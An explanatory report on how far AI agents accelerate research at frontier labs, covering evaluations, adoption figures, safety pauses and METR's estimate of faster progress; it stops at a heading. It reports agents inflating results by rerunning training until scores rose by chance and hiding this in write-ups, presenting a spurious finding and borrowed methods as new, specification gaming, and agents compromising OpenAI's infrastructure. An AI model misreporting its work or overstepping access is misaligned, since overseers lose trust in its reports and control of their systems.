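If a lab has ten times as many ideas to choose from, it finds ten times as many good ones with perfect judgement, but gets no benefit if it chooses at random. Agents that only produce more ideas therefore leave the lab dependent on whoever ranks them.

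### Can Claude pick a better next step?

Anthropic tested a small-scale version of this judgement. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 in which the researcher temporarily led the session off course. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

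The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. This rose to 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a sample this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 6 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The 64 percent figure is weaker evidence, because almost any alternative looks good next to a known mistake. Anthropic acknowledged this and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

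If every decision resembled one set or the other, the model's suggestions would be better on average only when more than two-thirds of decisions were detours. If one in ten were a detour, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion 24 percent of the time. Most real decisions probably fall between the two sets, so nobody knows the true figure, but Anthropic's researchers still seem to have much better judgement than its models did in April.

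Hindsight distorts both halves of the test. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly in one set and well in the other, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion in either. The test also covered only small decisions about what to look at next. Choosing what a team should work on for six months is harder, and finding out whether the choice was right takes much longer.

### Tasks with an automatic score

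Agents do far better when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing every correctness check. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so labs shouldn't expect similar gains in real training runs.

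Agents have also done well on a more open-ended problem. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

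They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a high score on small models wasn't enough to show that the method was useful. Finding out whether it was useful took further work on large models.

An automatic score can reward new ideas as well as tuning. In one public contest, entrants train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable set a record with new ideas, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly shortened the training schedule. The title also mentions specification gaming, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the rules, so someone still has to check how an agent got its score.

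### InnovationEval

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Owen and Bye asked agents to match a published training technique. The test covers a whole research project, from the first idea to the write-up. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye tested two models that had never seen the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. They gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

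Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for training time gives the 15 percent mentioned earlier. Owen and Bye think Sol got even that by copying older methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until some scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described this at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also presented their methods as new, although these drew on existing work and had little effect.

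The trick works because scores vary randomly from run to run. If a lab runs a useless method ten times, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Someone who sees only that score would have to read the agent's records or run the method again to learn that it is useless.

Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it, but did not acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out.

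This is strong evidence that labs can't yet accept an agent's research report without checking it. It is weaker evidence about how agents compare with people, because published techniques are the attempts that succeeded, and most human attempts to invent one presumably fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same chips. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

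InnovationEval was scored automatically, as was the test on which Mythos Preview far outdid skilled people. The important difference seems to be how much time and computing power an agent needs to get a reliable score. A timer produces a clear result almost at once, so an agent can try hundreds of changes. The image-classifier contest runs each entry 200 times, which reduces the random variation in the average by a factor of 14. A lab can't practically repeat an experiment that many times when each run takes days on many chips. For large experiments, computing power can therefore limit checking as much as human attention does.

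### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected any of this work or asked for changes if an employee had handed it in.

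Experiments are hard to check, as one failure shows. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The data were real and the arithmetic may well have been right, so only someone who understood the set-up would know that the finding was false.

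Work that meets 65 percent of the requirements saves less than 65 percent of the time, because a person still has to find what is wrong with it. The savings jump when a model becomes good enough that nobody has to fix its output. This has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test and now partly automates. But newer models haven't yet reached this point on the other tasks. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

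Kapoor and his colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They want to know whether a few persistent bottlenecks will cancel out most of the speed-up elsewhere, as they explain in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They had agents work on the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to assess the results. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

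The agents did the engineering without help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged how good a paper has to be, and they were bad at backtracking when an approach failed. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample. The original authors may also have been hard to impress, since they had spent months on the same questions.

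It isn't clear how much of this failure better tools could fix. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, includes an outside view that the system had too few guardrails and tighter software around the model would solve some of the problems. The agents stuck with their first hypothesis for too long, reviewed their own work too leniently and left much of their time and computing power unused. A lab could fix some of this with fairly simple rules, such as requiring an agent to consider several hypotheses before picking one. If such rules work, part of what looks like poor judgement is an adjustment lag.

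Agents are also getting better at work that only people can judge. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, well enough for a paying client to accept. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5, almost double the figure for Opus 4.8. Better software around the models accounts for some of the increase. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

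### Does novel work always need people?

Better agents wouldn't remove the human bottleneck if every new piece of research brought new decisions that only people could make. Liang argues roughly this, using the model in which a project twice as big needs about twice the human effort. A decision counts as new if the agent can't guess what the person wants. Human effort stops growing with a project's size only if agents no longer need people for anything, including instructions, checks and corrections.

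The model also allows for how much of the work a computer can check. In one version, the human effort per decision is:

effort = *n* × (1 − 0.8 × *v*) + 0.05 × (1 − *v*) + 0.02

Here *n* is the share of decisions that are novel, and *v* is how far a computer can check the result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). One unit of effort is the work of explaining one novel decision to the agent. The terms are, in order, the effort of giving instructions, the effort of checking, and a small fixed effort for coordination. The table shows the result for routine work (*n* = 0.1) and highly novel work (*n* = 0.8).

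| | No automatic checking | Complete automatic checking |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Highly novel work | 0.87 | 0.18 |

With complete automatic checking, highly novel work needs about as much human effort as routine work does without it. This fits the results from Anthropic's tests, where agents needed little help once people had set a goal and a score. Nearly all the reduction in human effort on novel work comes from the agent correcting itself, since checking by people adds only 0.05 to the effort to begin with. The numbers are Liang's assumptions, so the formula illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

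Even with perfect checking, finding the right answer takes some effort, because knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. Liang also points out that people often discover what they want only when they see a proposal. A researcher might ask for a technique that raises a score, then reject the one proposed because it makes the model harder to control, which adds an instruction that nobody could have written in advance.

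Two weaknesses limit what the argument implies for labs. First, a project can become less novel, because a lab that runs thousands of similar experiments can write down once how to set them up, what to compare them with and when to stop. Liang accepts that this kind of work turns novel decisions into routine ones. Second, in the model, people always decide what the work is for. This leaves out AI systems that choose their own research questions, which full automation of AI research would require. So the argument shows that human effort will be a bottleneck until models acquire good judgement, but not that it will remain one afterwards.

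### How much time scientists spend checking

Outside the labs, checking AI output takes up a noticeable part of the time AI saves, but far from all of it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours before checking and spends a quarter of that time on checks still saves more than five hours.

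These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first developer trial gives reason to distrust such estimates. The survey's participants came from online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Several of the people who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI tools to scientists.

About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Anthropic's surplus of ideas looks like the same problem. But a biologist with too many hypotheses has to wait for cells to grow or animals to age, while an AI lab mostly has to wait for chips.

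*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of 1,819 academics, found that they asked AI for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They often let AI suggest broad directions to explore, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked for help refining it. They may just enjoy choosing their own questions, so this doesn't show that AI would have chosen badly.

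The survey probably makes checking look easier than it is in an AI lab. Most of the scientists surveyed used AI for tasks such as reading and writing, where a person sees each answer. A researcher who leaves agents running overnight may find hundreds of results in the morning, and some of the errors will be as hard to spot as Astra's.

### Which checks a lab can automate

Labs can already hand some of the checking to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 79 percent of a set of training-run checks but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models. Checks like these have fairly clear right answers, so a lab can build tests for them and train its models to do better. The delay in this part of the work looks like an adjustment lag.

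People also don't have to check everything to trust an agent with routine jobs. If a lab picks 300 of an agent's jobs at random, checks them carefully and finds no errors, it can be about 95 percent confident that the agent gets fewer than 1 percent of such jobs wrong. At 20 minutes per check, this takes 100 hours. That is little work for a lab, even if it has to repeat the checks for every new AI model, and the amount is the same whether the agent does three thousand jobs or three million. In Liang's model, by contrast, the amount of checking always grows with output.

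But sampling measures how often an agent makes mistakes without finding most of them, so it isn't enough where one bad change could ruin an expensive training run. It also works only if the person checking can recognize an error, and InnovationEval suggests that a polished write-up can make errors hard to recognize. Automated reviewers don't yet solve this problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that one reviewer built to assess research papers can't be trusted by itself.

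The same method doesn't work for rare decisions. A lab that trains three frontier models a year would need a century to observe 300 decisions about what to put in them. It has to rely on evidence from smaller models, the reasons an agent gives, and people who have seen a few large runs succeed or fail. These people will probably remain a bottleneck for longer than code reviewers, but they may not slow the lab down much if agents can prepare the evidence quickly, because it makes few such decisions.

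Choosing research questions is harder to classify. Anthropic argues that Claude's ability to do this may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On this view, people who spend all their time setting the direction can guide far more work than before, even if Claude never develops good research judgement.

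That is plausible for incremental work, but it understates how much judgement such work requires. The agents in InnovationEval were trying to make only a modest improvement to a training method, and they still couldn't tell which directions were promising. If each agent needs a person to tell it when to abandon an approach, the number of people with good judgement limits how many agents a lab can use well.

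Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in its next-step test fits this, as do the gains on the Remote Labor Index. A lab can help models acquire judgement sooner by recording which experiments its best researchers chose and how they turned out, then training models on those records. This would be a complementary investment, and the delay would end once the models had learned the skill. But the records would contain many small decisions and few large ones, so models will probably learn to choose experiments long before they learn to choose research programmes.

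## How fast labs have rebuilt their work around AI agents

The argument about delay is largely about how long a lab takes to build the tools, rules and habits that agents need. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how their work has changed since early 2025. Each company counts something different, so comparing the figures requires some care.

### Anthropic

Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots into their editors. The larger change came in February 2025, when the company launched a research preview of Claude Code, which could edit and run code itself. Before the launch, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Fifteen months later, in May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80 percent.

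That figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes a similar figure for that month from the company's securities filing.

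Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, and climbed faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, a jump so large that the figure may be based on a different way of counting code.

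Both turning points came when the models could do something new, and output responded quickly, as one would expect if engineers could use each improvement almost as soon as they got it. But the engineers were also learning how to use agents throughout this period, and the chart can't separate the two effects.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This is a better indication of who directs the work than the share of code written by AI, because people can still direct every step when AI writes nearly all the code. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The measure weights tasks by the human working time they involve and relies partly on Claude's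 own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By this measure, Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.

A year after Claude Code appeared, Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research. This delay was probably due mostly to weak agents rather than slow adjustment. According to Anthropic, Claude completed about 26 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems without needing correction in November 2025, and about 76 percent in May 2026. If these figures are roughly right, staff handed over large pieces of work within months of the models becoming reliable enough to do them.

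These results may be too favorable, since another copy of Claude judges the sessions. Engineers may also have learned to choose better problems for Claude. One employee started "leaning hard into Claudifying" in about May 2025 and had stopped writing code by the end of the year, about seven months later.

### OpenAI

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by what the same use would cost an outside customer. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median was more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The Rundown AI reports that the median had reached $2,400 by October, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

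The median therefore quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over a working year of 250 days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher, although running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than its list prices. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

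The agents' running time has grown more slowly than spending. Until June 2026, it totaled less than the time people worked. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher. So running time less than doubled while median spending quadrupled. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models or settings. Or typical researchers may have been catching up with the heavy users who had accounted for most of the total, which would mean that heavy use spread through much of the organization in a few months.

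Researchers also began to use agents for different tasks. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output.

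The growth in technical help from AI agents is some of the best evidence against a long lag. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. An Anthropic employee noticed something similar and partly regretted it, because small favours had been a way for people to work together.

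People went to office hours largely to get unwritten knowledge about a lab's software, which those who expect a long delay think will hold agents back. Agents seem to have learned much of it, or found ways to do without it, in under a year. But troubleshooting is an easy case, because an agent can usually find out quickly whether a broken job now runs. Trial and error is less useful for learning which results to trust.

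OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over this period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers making better choices about what to delegate, and learning to make those choices is a complementary investment.

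When the success rate doubles, the time saved can more than double. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour explaining each one and checking the result, and redoes every failed task from scratch. The researcher saves an average of 11 minutes per task at a success rate of 23 percent and 53 minutes at 46 percent. Delegating can go from barely to clearly worthwhile within months, which may partly explain why use rose so suddenly.

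In practice, people often step in to rescue a task instead of starting again. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim seems generous, because the system finishes about a third of day-long tasks without help and so still takes up a lot of somebody's time.

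Agents remain weakest where the work is complex or hard to define. They handled routine checks on training runs well but failed most of the complex coding tasks related to running models. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

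### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's figures look very different. In October 2026 the company reported that agents generated 11.9 percent of its code changes in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. People steered or contributed to the other 88 percent.

But Google as a whole also reports that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives earlier figures of 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in the autumn of 2025. Human developers review this code, and AI may have written it a few lines at a time while a person worked on the same file. An agent-generated change, by contrast, is a complete piece of work that the agent produced without steering. The table compares the main measures.

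| Company | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Google | New code generated by AI | 25% (October 2024) | 75% (2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development led by Claude, weighted by working time | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes generated by agents | 7.5% (April 2026) | 11.9% (September 2026) |
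| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours finished without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |

Anthropic's 80 or 90 percent is therefore not comparable with DeepMind's 11.9 percent. If an Anthropic engineer directs Claude through a change, it adds to Anthropic's figure, but DeepMind would count the same change as steered by a person. The closest match for Anthropic's code share is Google's 75 percent, and the gap between them is small. DeepMind's figure is more like the 26 percent of work that Claude leads at Anthropic, although Anthropic allows for human supervision and weights by time, while DeepMind counts changes of any size.

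The difference in growth is harder to attribute to different definitions. DeepMind's share rose 1.6-fold in five months, while Anthropic's rose at least 26-fold in six. Anthropic's growth rate is so high partly because its share started near zero, but that share also rose by about 25 percentage points, compared with 4.4 at DeepMind.

The choice of tools may be one reason. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that some DeepMind teams have had permission to use Claude Code alongside Google's own models, which has caused friction over whether everyone should use the same tools. The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated* cites a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to unify its separate coding projects, amid concern that Anthropic was gaining ground. Such disputes slow a company's adjustment, but its managers can settle them. Anthropic had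 an easier choice because its staff already used the tool it sold.

DeepMind may also be catching up quickly. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of its Gemini models, said that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the resources and carry out the work. This is a bigger step than letting agents write code, because chips are among a lab's most valuable resources. But DeepMind hasn't disclosed how large the agents' share is, so this could be a small trial.

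### What the labs had to build

Labs first had to build harnesses for their agents. A harness is software that gives a model files, commands and instructions and lets it work through many steps. Labs can spread the cost of a harness over many uses because they also sell it. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick says the harness from Google's coding tool Antigravity will also power agents in Search, the Gemini app and the company's cloud services. A factory owner in 1900 who worked out a good layout for electric machines had no second market for it.

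Agents also needed containers, which are isolated environments where they can run code without affecting other systems. OpenAI, which trains its models with a service that supplies containers, had to rebuild them with stricter controls in the summer of 2026. It also expanded its monitoring of what agents do. Anthropic added automated code review when its engineers could no longer keep up with reviews.

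Some of the strain falls on systems that labs don't own. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion code commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, and its chief operating officer said the company was pushing hard to add capacity. This resembles the small manufacturer's dependence on the local electric utility, but it is milder because a lab can move its code elsewhere.

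Agents have done some of the repairs themselves. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, mostly because fixing other people's bugs means understanding a lot of unfamiliar code.

### Whether new models make the tools obsolete

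METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and current public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At that rate, the time horizon more than triples in the six months a lab might spend building a tool. If a team started building software to divide long projects into four-hour pieces, models could handle pieces of more than 12 hours by the time the software was ready. The title of Kilpatrick's interview, *Why the Model Eats the Harness*, describes this outcome.

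Other tools keep their value because even a stronger agent needs isolated environments, rules about which systems it may access, tests, and monitoring. New models also don't seem to have set OpenAI back as they did the unluckiest lab in the earlier example. OpenAI's agent use kept rising as it changed models, and in August its researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025.

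METR's trend also poorly predicts when models will take over the least well-defined work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs will therefore still need ways to bring human judgement into long projects, and tools for this should stay useful longer than tools that only keep an agent on track.

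### Delays chosen for safety

Labs have also slowed down on purpose. In these cases, unlike in an adjustment lag, the lab already knows how to go faster, and the delay lasts as long as its leaders think the risk justifies it.

According to OpenAI's records, the company shut down its container service on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Computing power for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows to the stricter system. OpenAI chose to pause training, but the time teams spent adapting was an ordinary adjustment lag, which seems to have lasted weeks.

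On August 7, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop and implies that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting, so the restriction mostly moved chips to those experiments.

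Some safety measures use resources for as long as they are in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds a 20 percent overhead in computing power. If that reduced the compute available for experiments by a fifth, Greenblatt's production function implies that algorithms would improve about 10 percent more slowly. Reorganizing work would not remove this overhead, but monitoring that uses less compute could.

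Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also said it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 9 percent in 14 days, so researchers who wait lose fairly little. The wait would matter more if a new model were a sudden leap in capability, or if it greatly sped up work on its successor.

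### Why adoption is not the same as payoff

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose more in fifteen months than electricity's share of American factory power did in the twenty years after 1899. But factory productivity surged only after electric motors supplied more than half of that power. Like the electric share of factory power, the share of code that AI writes measures how much a technology is used. The share of work that agents lead and the computing power they control are closer measures of how far a lab has redesigned its work, and those figures are much lower.

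Labs have also had little time to rebuild their work around agents. The firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study took five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers, and Claude Code is less than two years old. Labs are adopting agents faster than those firms changed their working practices, but nobody can yet know how much benefit is still to come.

AI can write most of a lab's code while making its engineers only modestly more productive. Suppose engineers used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code, and Claude now writes 90 percent of that code without taking any of their time. The same work then takes them 73 percent as long, so they are about 1.4 times as fast. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

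Claude's 800 fixes show why such output is hard to value. The engineer estimated that they amounted to four years of work, but Anthropic had never thought the job worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes were useful, but less so than four extra years of work on the company's priorities would have been. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

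Targets can distort adoption figures further. TechSpot reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Staff with a target like that have a reason to use agents even where the agents don't help. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how much code they write, which makes its figures somewhat more informative.

More direct evidence of what agents are worth comes from one of OpenAI's surveys, in which the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. Labour uplift would be lower still, because adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff by the same proportion. Even 1.7 is far below the fourfold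 gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, although the agents in OpenAI's survey were newer.

The survey question was hypothetical, and respondents may have been reluctant to give up their colleagues even so. If they imagined losing those colleagues permanently, three months with agents must be worth much more to them than this calculation suggests. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher is also inconclusive, because the company had much more computing power than a year earlier.

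## Whether AI progress has sped up at the labs

Automating research benefits a lab when its models start to improve faster. The usual measure of this is a capability index like Epoch AI's, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, and Google DeepMind has a separate index.

Epoch AI's index treats each benchmark as an exam with a fixed difficulty:

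expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more point of capability raises its score to 73 percent. A model three points above the difficulty scores 95 percent, and one more point raises its score only to 98 percent. So the index gets less precise as the benchmarks become too easy for the models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's account of its index, notes that most benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview.

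Index scores tend to rise in a straight line over time, which corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. If the line becomes twice as steep, the time horizon doubles in half the time.

### What each view predicts

If labs face an adjustment lag, the index should rise at its old pace or slightly slower while agents take over more of the work, and speed up only after the lab has rebuilt its tools and routines. If AI research has no such lag, the index should rise faster as agents take on more work. If experiment compute limits progress, the index may speed up a little at first, but its growth rate should then hold steady however much work the agents do, until research compute starts to grow faster than before.

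These predictions are hard to tell apart over a short period because an index always trails the research behind it. A lab has to test an idea, build it into a model and train that model before any benchmark can measure the gain. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that pretraining improvements take three to six months to show up. An index therefore can't distinguish a lab that adapted to agents immediately from one that took a few extra months.

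### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the most thorough outside study of the question, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

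METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

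METR also guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The acceleration is the 0.9 above the old rate, so AI contributes about 0.7, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. This is probably the source of the 1.7 figure that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward.

Lorica (2026) also reports, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

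Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. According to Cotra, the redacted parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

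The hidden evidence may not make the case much stronger. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite uncertain how to put it together. In METR's favour, the result went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

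The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches that threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk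 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has.

### When the acceleration began

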